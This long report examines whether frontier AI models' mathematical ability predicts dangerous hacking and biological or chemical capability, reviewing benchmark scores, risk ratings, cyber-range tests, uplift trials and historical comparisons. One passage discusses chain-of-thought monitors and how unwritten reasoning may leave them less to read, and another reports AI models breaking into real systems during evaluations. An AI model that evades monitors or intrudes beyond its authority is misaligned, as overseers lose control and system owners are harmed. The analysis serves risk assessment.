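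Attackers also work on live targets. A failed proof attempt uses only computing time, while a failed attack may crash the target or set off an alarm. Defenders can then disconnect machines, change passwords or install a repair. Unlike a proof, which remains valid, an exploit stops working on each computer whose owner fixes the flaw.

If mathematical reasoning were driving the gains in hacking, models would be expected to improve most at the parts of hacking that resemble mathematics. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of the model by the security company Irregular, carried out with OpenAI's cooperation. In a set of 22 short tasks, Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100 per cent, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. At avoiding detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. These results fit the prediction, but the evidence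 is limited because each category contains only a handful of tasks and the same pattern would be expected if the gains came from training on code.

### How OpenAI reached its rating

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and it told the public the next day. Until then the company had rated its models no higher than "High" in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out in the announcement:

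- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every degree of severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them.
- It can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when told only what the attack should achieve.

("Hardened" systems have extra protections that limit what an attacker can do with any single flaw.)

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Its headline evidence was a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a description of each flaw and its fix, and must write an exploit. It can earn up to 16 marks per flaw, and marks from any of five attempts count. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

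OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated, because Astra could have read about the flaws during training. The company therefore built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 per cent, according to noze's article *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's drop from 100 per cent may be partly due to stricter marking, since OpenAI describes the newer results only in terms of complete exploits. The newer set is still the better evidence, and Astra's lead on it is proportionally much larger. While working on these known flaws, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

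The table combines OpenAI's results, some of them as listed by noze, with Irregular's.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known browser flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit newer browser flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in varied software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
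| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Work out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws, nearly all of them zero-days | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack current software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out a long attack in many stages | 27% | 59% |

The SRE-Bench results show that, at least in reverse engineering, greater reliability at what older models could already do doesn't fully explain Astra's gain. Given four attempts at each of the 262 challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 per cent. If its failures had been random and equally likely on every challenge, four attempts should have raised its score to about 96 per cent (1 − 0.441⁴, where 0.441 is its failure rate on a single attempt). So nearly a third of the challenges were probably well beyond it. Astra solved more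 challenges on its first attempt than GPT-5.6 Sol did in four, and it solved 99.2 per cent in four.

The expert-led assessments matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate copies of itself. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken through a widely used browser's protections. The specialists then noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release. This took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

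Irregular's results are less dramatic. Its FrontierCyber tests use real products with no planted flaws. Astra found zero-days in a common database system, a browser engine and an up-to-date phone, but the browser attack worked only because the testers had switched off one of the browser's main protections. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

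OpenAI and Irregular may have reached different results because they allowed the model different amounts of time and help, or because "hardened" covers a wide range. Either way, the first condition requires exploits in *many* hardened systems, and OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, so the rating involves some extrapolation. That is reasonable for a safety threshold, since testers can only show the minimum a model can do, but the public evidence for the first condition is weaker than a "Critical" rating would lead readers to expect.

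Irregular also found that human judgements of difficulty were a poor guide to which challenges models would solve. Astra solved 63 per cent of the "Easy" challenges, 30 per cent of the "Medium" ones and 39 per cent of the "Hard" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent, so its success rose slightly with predicted difficulty. People may therefore be wrong to infer that a model can hack because it can do something they consider harder, such as prove a famous theorem, since their ranking of difficulty may not hold for models even within hacking.

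### An outside test of the second condition

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in. AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a much harder range that follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted route. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it the first time anyone used it.

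GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Working this way resembles mathematical research more than applying a known recipe does.

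GPT-6.2 Astra solved this range in all 12 runs, which implies with 95 per cent confidence that it would succeed at least 78 per cent of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the second condition. A setup error weakens that support a little. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The runs therefore tested what happens after the first break-in better than the break-in itself. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

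The network also had automatic defences but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests, so a member of the public would not get the same help. However, AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do more with a better setup.

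By then OpenAI had also given a cheaper model the Critical rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Thesis9 reports that both meet the Critical threshold. The first model had reached it eleven weeks earlier.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic had announced a jump in hacking ability four months before OpenAI did. It judged Claude Mythos Preview so capable that it limited access and set up Project Glasswing, a programme worth more than $100 million, to help selected organisations secure important software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

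Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, an online collection of notes on AI research, the review found a real and large jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, which put it well past GPT-5.5, but an unclear gain in its ability to find them. Project Glasswing had produced a surge of newly reported flaws, but its participants had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. A team that pays for ten times as many searches will find more flaws even if the model is unchanged, so the surge alone can't show how much better the model was.

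A model that is good only at exploiting flaws endangers organisations that are slow to install patches, because it can quickly turn a published flaw into an attack. A model that finds new flaws also endangers organisations that patch promptly, because no patch exists yet for those flaws.

Astra's scores don't show clearly whether it improved more at finding flaws or at exploiting them. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 percentage points on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding, and by 12 on ExploitGym, which supplies the flaw and tests exploitation. But Sol's score on SEC-bench Pro left little room for improvement. Astra eliminated 30 per cent of Sol's failures on that test, compared with 17 per cent on ExploitGym. The zero-days that turned up in OpenAI's and Irregular's tests are firmer evidence of discovery, because they can't be memorised answers and don't depend on how much the rest of the industry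 spent.

Anthropic's later models have improved in smaller steps. Epoch AI described the improvement in Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as modest. In a later system card, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released, and that they matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests. noze lists Fable 5.1 at 30.4 per cent on ExploitGym, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Astra.

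### What the timing can show

OpenAI did not mention mathematics in its August or September statements about Astra's hacking ability. In August it credited "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity", and in September it described tests of hacking. Readers could naturally suppose that the gains in mathematics had caused the gains in hacking, because Astra's theorems and the first warning about its hacking came out within a week of each other and news reports mentioned both.

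OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath alongside 100 per cent on ExploitBench. But it credits the model as a whole to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which would mean that the mathematical and cybersecurity abilities had a common origin, rather than the first producing the second.

The lack of any mention of mathematics is also weak evidence, because a company explaining a security rating will naturally cite security tests, whatever made the model good at them. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, however, Anthropic attributes any hacking skill to "its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". Those capabilities could include reasoning learned from mathematics, code or both.

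The dates don't show which skill the model acquired first, because they record only when OpenAI tested it and chose to publish. If the security team had tested Astra in July, the warning might have come before the theorems. The August results do show that one general-purpose model had both abilities at a very high level. This is further evidence that the abilities are correlated, but it doesn't explain why.

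OpenAI could learn more by testing copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If scores on hacking tests rose during training on mathematics alone, that would be good evidence of transfer. If they rose only during training on code, the case that mathematics caused the improvement would be much weaker. This would cost far less than training two large models from scratch.

As an early warning, the theorems were useful for less than a week, because by 7 August OpenAI had direct results from hacking tests.

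Mathematics tests are also relevant to a different security problem, monitoring what a model plans to do. OpenAI uses monitoring systems that read a model's chain of thought and stop it if it seems to be planning an unauthorised attack. The GPT-6 Astra card reports AISI's tests of how hard a competition problem Astra could solve without writing down any reasoning. Astra had a 50 per cent chance of success on problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do so much unwritten reasoning may leave a monitor less to read, so this gain in mathematics is relevant to security even if none of the skill transfers to hacking. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether the model actually evades monitors.

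### From test scores to real attacks

For months after April, attacks did not surge as they should have if test scores translated directly into harm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued repairs at record rates since June, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, models from four leading companies had entered real systems during security evaluations. These intrusions included the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI says Astra had no part. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, which needed little of the skill that ExploitBench measures.

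By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models", which anyone can download, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

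Some of the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC describes use cheap models, not the few that settle famous conjectures. An alarm triggered by a model proving a great theorem would have missed these attacks. It is meant to warn of attackers using the strongest models to find and exploit new flaws on a large scale, which had not visibly happened by November.

The delay may have several causes. The strongest models refuse many hacking requests, and their developers restrict the most advanced functions. Criminals may also have little use for zero-days while old flaws and stolen passwords still work. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase the speed, efficiency and scale of hostile groups' work without fundamentally changing their goals. Developers' restrictions will prevent less misuse as open models catch up, and old flaws will become less useful as organisations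 repair them. The delay is therefore better evidence about attackers' current incentives than about what the models would allow them to do.

A complete simulated intrusion also cost little, at a median of $168, so an attacker could afford to try hundreds of companies and fail at most of them. Unlike Zero Energy, real networks have staff who respond to intrusions, but many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks overnight.

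### What defenders gain

The models' clearest real-world effect so far has been on software repairs. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", but warned that Britain faced a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents.

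AISI tested the defensive use of AI models on its own research platform. For two weeks, staff used several leading models to search a test version for flaws. They found and fixed several, including one in the platform's cloud systems that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. OpenAI likewise had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it had found in the browser and the operating system, and sent the findings to the maintainers.

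Whether defenders gain an advantage over attackers depends partly on whether they can find and fix all of a program's flaws. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and a model has a 95 per cent chance of finding each. A defender who runs it once will find all 20 only about 36 per cent of the time, and an attacker may need only one that the defender missed. But an attacker with the same model will tend to miss the same flaws, so a defender who searches first removes most of what the attacker could have found. This advantage disappears when the attacker has a better model or spends more on the search, which is a reason to give defenders the strongest models early, as Project Glasswing did.

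Finding a flaw is only the start of a defender's work. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers for now because defenders can't yet use it as freely. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. Defenders often face problems that aren't technical. Before anyone can repair a hospital's booking system, for example, someone has to agree to take it offline, and someone else has to check that the repair doesn't break the link to the pharmacy.

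A published repair also gives attackers information about the flaw it fixes. ExploitBench provides the model with the same information, and Astra scored 100 per cent. Astra may have memorised some of the answers, and it scored lower on the newer flaws, but owners who once had weeks to install an update may now have days. The record numbers of repairs therefore protect organisations that install them quickly, but could leave slower ones worse off than before.

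## Evidence from biology and chemistry

A computer can usually check an exploit or a short proof within seconds, but checking a biological or chemical design requires someone to make it, wait, and measure what it does. A failed experiment may still not show whether the design was wrong or the lab work was done badly.

Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A model that takes ten seconds per attempt can make a thousand in under three hours. A researcher whose experiment takes a week would need about 19 years to run a thousand of them one at a time. Running 96 in parallel would cut that to about ten weeks, but someone would still have to pay for the materials and prepare all the samples.

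For this reason Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI to speed up science unevenly, with "computationally verifiable fields advancing more rapidly" than others. They argue that as ideas become almost effortless to produce, the equipment and money for testing them become the scarce resources. Simulations can filter out bad ideas, but most are crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well only because of a simulator's errors.

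One of their examples is that the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite much better software. This is less reassuring about weapons than it looks, because a large part of that cost comes from clinical trials for safety and effectiveness, which someone making a poison doesn't need to run.

### Where reasoning could help an attacker

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the resources otherwise available, usually the internet. A model that reproduces a textbook perfectly gives no uplift to someone who already has the book.

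A weapons effort needs knowledge, a design, materials, laboratory work and a means of delivery. Reasoning can contribute most to the knowledge and the design, though someone copying a known weapon can skip most of the design work. Reasoning can also help someone plan how to obtain materials, but it can't supply them, and it can suggest why an experiment failed, but it can't provide the manual skill to perform one. Delivery involves some calculation, but it also requires equipment and outdoor trials that other people may notice.

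An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which stage holds attackers back. Suppose a group has a 50 per cent chance of getting the knowledge right, 50 per cent for the design, 40 per cent for materials, 10 per cent for laboratory work and 25 per cent for delivery. Its chance of succeeding at all five stages is 0.25 per cent. An AI system that made the knowledge and the design certain would raise this to 1 per cent. One that only raised the chance of laboratory success from 10 to 50 per cent would raise it slightly more, to 1.25 per cent. A system that did both would raise it to 5 per cent, twenty times the original figure.

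In practice, the stages aren't independent, since a group that understands the science will also waste fewer materials and make fewer mistakes in the lab. But the example shows that even a perfect adviser is of limited help if the main difficulty lies elsewhere.

### What models know

The best-known measure of practical knowledge in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer is marked correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

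Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions within their own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 55.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio measured 57.8 per cent, the highest score it had seen, when it left out questions that the model refused to answer.

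All-or-nothing marking makes the gap between Astra and the experts look larger than it is. Astra's score is two and a half times theirs, but it probably doesn't know two and a half times as much. If every question had seven statements, a virologist who judged 80 per cent of statements correctly would get about 21 per cent of the marks, and a model that judged 92 per cent correctly would get about 56 per cent.

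AI models can help people who know little biology with difficult biology tasks, at least those done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests. Some could use several leading models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

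The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were therefore not getting all the help available, and more practised users might gain more. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information with potential for misuse.

For written questions, then, the inference from mathematics holds up well, as the 2024 study of chat models had suggested.

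### What novices did in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this knowledge helps people do laboratory work. The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

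The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the group with AI:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew human cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
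| Grew human cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The group with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Their 95 per cent range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

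The trial can't show that AI gives no practical help, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the results make a very large effect from the models tested unlikely. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, so they overestimated both the novices and the models. An attacker would have a harder job than the participants, who were given a laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

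The models helped most with tasks such as growing cells, where step-by-step instructions were enough. They did worse at a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA, because they often proposed wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A novice may lose days to a wrong sequence because lab work doesn't produce an immediate error message, as programming does.

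Both studies used models from the same few months, but novices became about four times as accurate in one and perhaps 1.4 times as successful in the other. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, since answering a question and growing cells are different kinds of success. Still, the difference fits the view that reasoning helps more with the knowledge stage than with laboratory work.

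Earlier studies had also given mixed results. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found that it at most mildly improved the accuracy of their answers about creating biological threats, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues describes a later Anthropic study in which AI helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon.

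Bengio and colleagues conclude that models match or exceed experts on many relevant tests of knowledge, but that the effect on real risk remains very uncertain. This is partly because researchers who tried to measure how much a model helps with an actual weapon could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They therefore use harmless substitutes and sometimes withhold the results. It is unclear whether such tests overestimate or underestimate the danger.

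### Reversing the aim of a drug-discovery program

In one well-known case, the mathematics itself was dual-use. Some drug-discovery programs generate molecules and score them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. In 2022, researchers reversed the penalty in one such program so that it rewarded toxicity. Within hours, the program had generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known chemical agents and others new.

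The researchers didn't synthesise any of the molecules, so they showed that a program could list candidates, but not that anyone could make them or that the new ones were as poisonous as predicted. Suppose that 1 per cent of the molecules a program considers are extremely toxic, and that it flags 90 per cent of those but also, by mistake, 5 per cent of the rest. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged molecules would be extremely toxic. A list of 10,000 flagged molecules would still include about 1,500 extremely toxic ones, but nobody could tell which without making and testing them. Some would be impractical to make, and others would need ingredients that governments control.

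The list also dealt with finding a toxic substance, a stage that stops few attackers. Chemists have long known of extremely toxic substances, so an attacker doesn't need a new one. New molecules would matter more if they escaped controls based on lists of known substances.

This experiment is weak evidence that skill at proofs signals danger. Turning a penalty into a reward takes no mathematical talent, so a model that can prove theorems would not have made that step easier. The danger came from a specialised program and its training data.

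The same problem arises with biological design tools, which are models trained on proteins or genomes. Researchers used two of them to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which anyone built and tested a new human pathogen designed by AI. They also describe a survey that examined 57 leading tools in detail. According to Bengio and colleagues, 23 per cent of the leading tools (about 13) had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those (about 8) were fully open source.

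General-purpose models may still make these tools more dangerous by operating them for people who could not use them alone. Bengio and colleagues note that developers are adding chat interfaces to the tools, but that there has been little research on how much this helps beginners. If it helps a lot, general reasoning matters to the design stage, because a model good at planning and programming could run a tool that contains the biological knowledge the model lacks.

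### How developers rate current models

OpenAI rates Astra as High in biology and chemistry, one level below the Critical rating it gave the model in cybersecurity. High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Critical means it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could engineer a threat from start to finish without human help.

The High rating is a precaution. Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, but the evidence is less clear than that result suggests. One of the three covers tacit, hands-on knowledge. Astra scored 63 per cent on it, below the expert level of 80, and passed only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution against underestimating a model that has learned to refuse, but it can also make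 a model look more dangerous because its safety training worked. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative. On the fourth test, on how to repair faulty versions of published procedures, Astra scored at most 45 per cent, below the threshold of 54 per cent set by strong experts.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests for which both scores are public. SecureBio ran the last three tests in the table.

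| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how small changes affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict how well existing viral proteins enter cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% | none |
| World Class Biology | 67.6% | 61.6% | none |
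| Rebuild published biological AI models | 69% | 83% | none |

These results are the most direct evidence that mathematical skill is a weaker sign of danger in biology than in software. Astra can solve far harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing down its reasoning, and it more than tripled Sol's score on exploiting recent browser flaws. In biology, it clearly improved on Sol in only two of these six tests. One was the protein test, where the gain was larger in percentage terms but both models remained well below the threshold. The other was rebuilding AI models, which is largely a programming task.

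The comparison has limits. The thresholds are provisional, and OpenAI set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Some of Astra's scores come from a version without the usual refusals. The prediction tests may also depend more on experimental data than on reasoning, but so does much of biology, since nobody can deduce from first principles how a changed protein will behave in a cell.

OpenAI's rating is even weaker evidence about chemistry. The company gives biology and chemistry one combined rating and bases it mainly on biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe. Bengio and colleagues found that developers had generally paid less attention to chemical risks. Materials and equipment are also likely to be a larger part of the difficulty in chemistry, because an attacker has to produce all of a chemical weapon, while a virus copies itself once it infects someone.

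Anthropic draws a similar line between known and new weapons. Its CB-1 threshold concerns models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, between the two thresholds, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed that model between the same thresholds three months later, again with some uncertainty.

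Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. Its system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which teams used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, and 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered and whether an idea was new.

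A model that is bad at choosing between ideas can still be useful in mathematics, because Lean can reject a hundred bad proofs, but biologists have to decide which of a hundred plausible plans is worth a month of laboratory work. Until models can make that choice well, or testing becomes much cheaper, skill at generating ideas will be less useful in biology than in mathematics.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have met it. He also doubted that Anthropic's methods would give advance warning of the model that eventually reaches the threshold.

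### Whether tacit knowledge still holds attackers back

People who see tacit knowledge as the main remaining barrier can cite the laboratory trial. Its participants had eight weeks, a working laboratory and models without filters, and about one in twenty finished the central tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text at teaching people to keep samples sterile or to recognise healthy cells.

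The same trial also provides evidence for the other side. Growing cells was expected to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the participants without AI managed it. This suggests that experts, who learned these skills slowly and in person, may overestimate how much other people need to learn that way. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis, according to which the barrier is overstated and the newest models can accurately guide someone through recreating a live virus. But a beginner can still make mistakes when following accurate instructions.

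Since the trial, models have also become able to process video and talk a user through a problem as it happens. In the trial, 40 per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded even a photograph. However, those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more coaching of the kind available in 2025 would probably not have been enough.

Automated laboratories might remove the need for manual laboratory skill. In three experiments, a small OpenAI model wrote instructions that made a robot assemble DNA correctly. BioMARS used AI agents and a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do. In chemistry, two systems built on GPT-4 planned reactions and carried them out on automated equipment.

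Trained researchers who already had the robots set up all these demonstrations. Somebody still has to load the materials, keep the machine working and notice failures that its sensors miss. An attacker who uses someone else's automated laboratory also has to get past its owner, who can check what customers order. Automation therefore makes access, rather than skill, the main barrier, and this protects the public only if owners check orders and the machines don't become cheap enough for anyone to buy.

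Repeating the trial with current models and live video coaching would do more to settle the dispute than another written test. If completion rose from about 5 per cent to 25 per cent, it would be hard to argue that tacit knowledge is still a strong barrier. The models' rising virology scores would be much less alarming if completion stayed near 5 per cent, at least where novices are concerned.

Neither result would reveal much about trained scientists, who already have the tacit knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report continuing disagreement about whether AI mainly helps such people work faster or enables beginners to start. Trained scientists can also spot a model's mistakes and ask it better questions. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted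 scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. An attacker with laboratory skills may lack the kind of analysis that reasoning models do best, so a model's skill at mathematics is more worrying when its user is an expert than when the user is a novice.

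## The comparison with earlier scientific instruments

Scientists have acquired powerful tools before, some with military uses, and people on both sides of the argument about AI cite this history. Some find it reassuring because societies learned to live with telescopes, particle accelerators and computers. Others take it as a warning because governments strictly controlled some of these tools or what they produced.

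### Who makes the comparison

Mathematicians who compare AI to an instrument are usually concerned with understanding rather than danger. Le Chen (2026), in *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise*, presents a book-length proof drafted by AI models and likens the models to Galileo's telescope. Galileo reported in 1610 that Saturn consisted of three bodies, and Christiaan Huygens did not publish the explanation, a ring, until 1659. Chen expects AI to produce results faster than people can understand them, and when he released the book, no human had read its technical chapters in full. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) uses an older example, the planetary positions that Tycho Brahe recorded with the naked eye and Johannes Kepler later made sense of. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) suggests that an "AI lens" may let mathematicians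 see structures that were previously out of reach.

AI companies and governments use the comparison to argue for more access and investment. In *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*, a letter to the White House science office, OpenAI's Park (2025) compared computing power to particle accelerators, telescopes and supercomputers, all of which have military histories. Park said the company aimed to build "the next great scientific instrument" and asked the government to give researchers large-scale access to advanced AI.

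The US Department of Energy, which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, uses military value as a selling point for its Genesis Mission. The project will link AI systems, supercomputers and the equipment of 17 national laboratories. In an announcement carried by Fermilab (2025), the department promised "the world's most complex and powerful scientific instrument ever built". The department's *The Genesis Mission Platform* says the project will also strengthen national security. In Ames National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches Historic Genesis Mission to Drive AI-Powered Scientific Revolution*, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, presents the project as a successor to the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

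*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes the reassuring view that AI is about as risky as any other powerful technology. On this view, most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, have no interest in building weapons. But one of the precedents it discusses involved considerable restraint. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under safety guidelines agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California.

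Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, agrees that science has always been dual-use, but expects AI to make the problem worse and leaves open whether the old ways of managing dangerous technologies will still work. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) lists dual-use risk first among six problems that governments and research institutions must solve. It also cites a question the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck put to physicists at CERN, the European accelerator laboratory, in 1972: will we continue scientific research? Writers who use the comparison as a warning most often cite nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology.

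### The telescope

In August 1609 Galileo took Venetian senators up the bell tower of St Mark's and showed them distant ships through a telescope that magnified about eight times. A few days later he presented the instrument to the doge. He wrote that a fleet with one could spot an enemy at least two hours before the enemy spotted the fleet, and he left it to the doge to decide whether anyone should make more. The Senate offered him his professorship for life and nearly doubled his salary.

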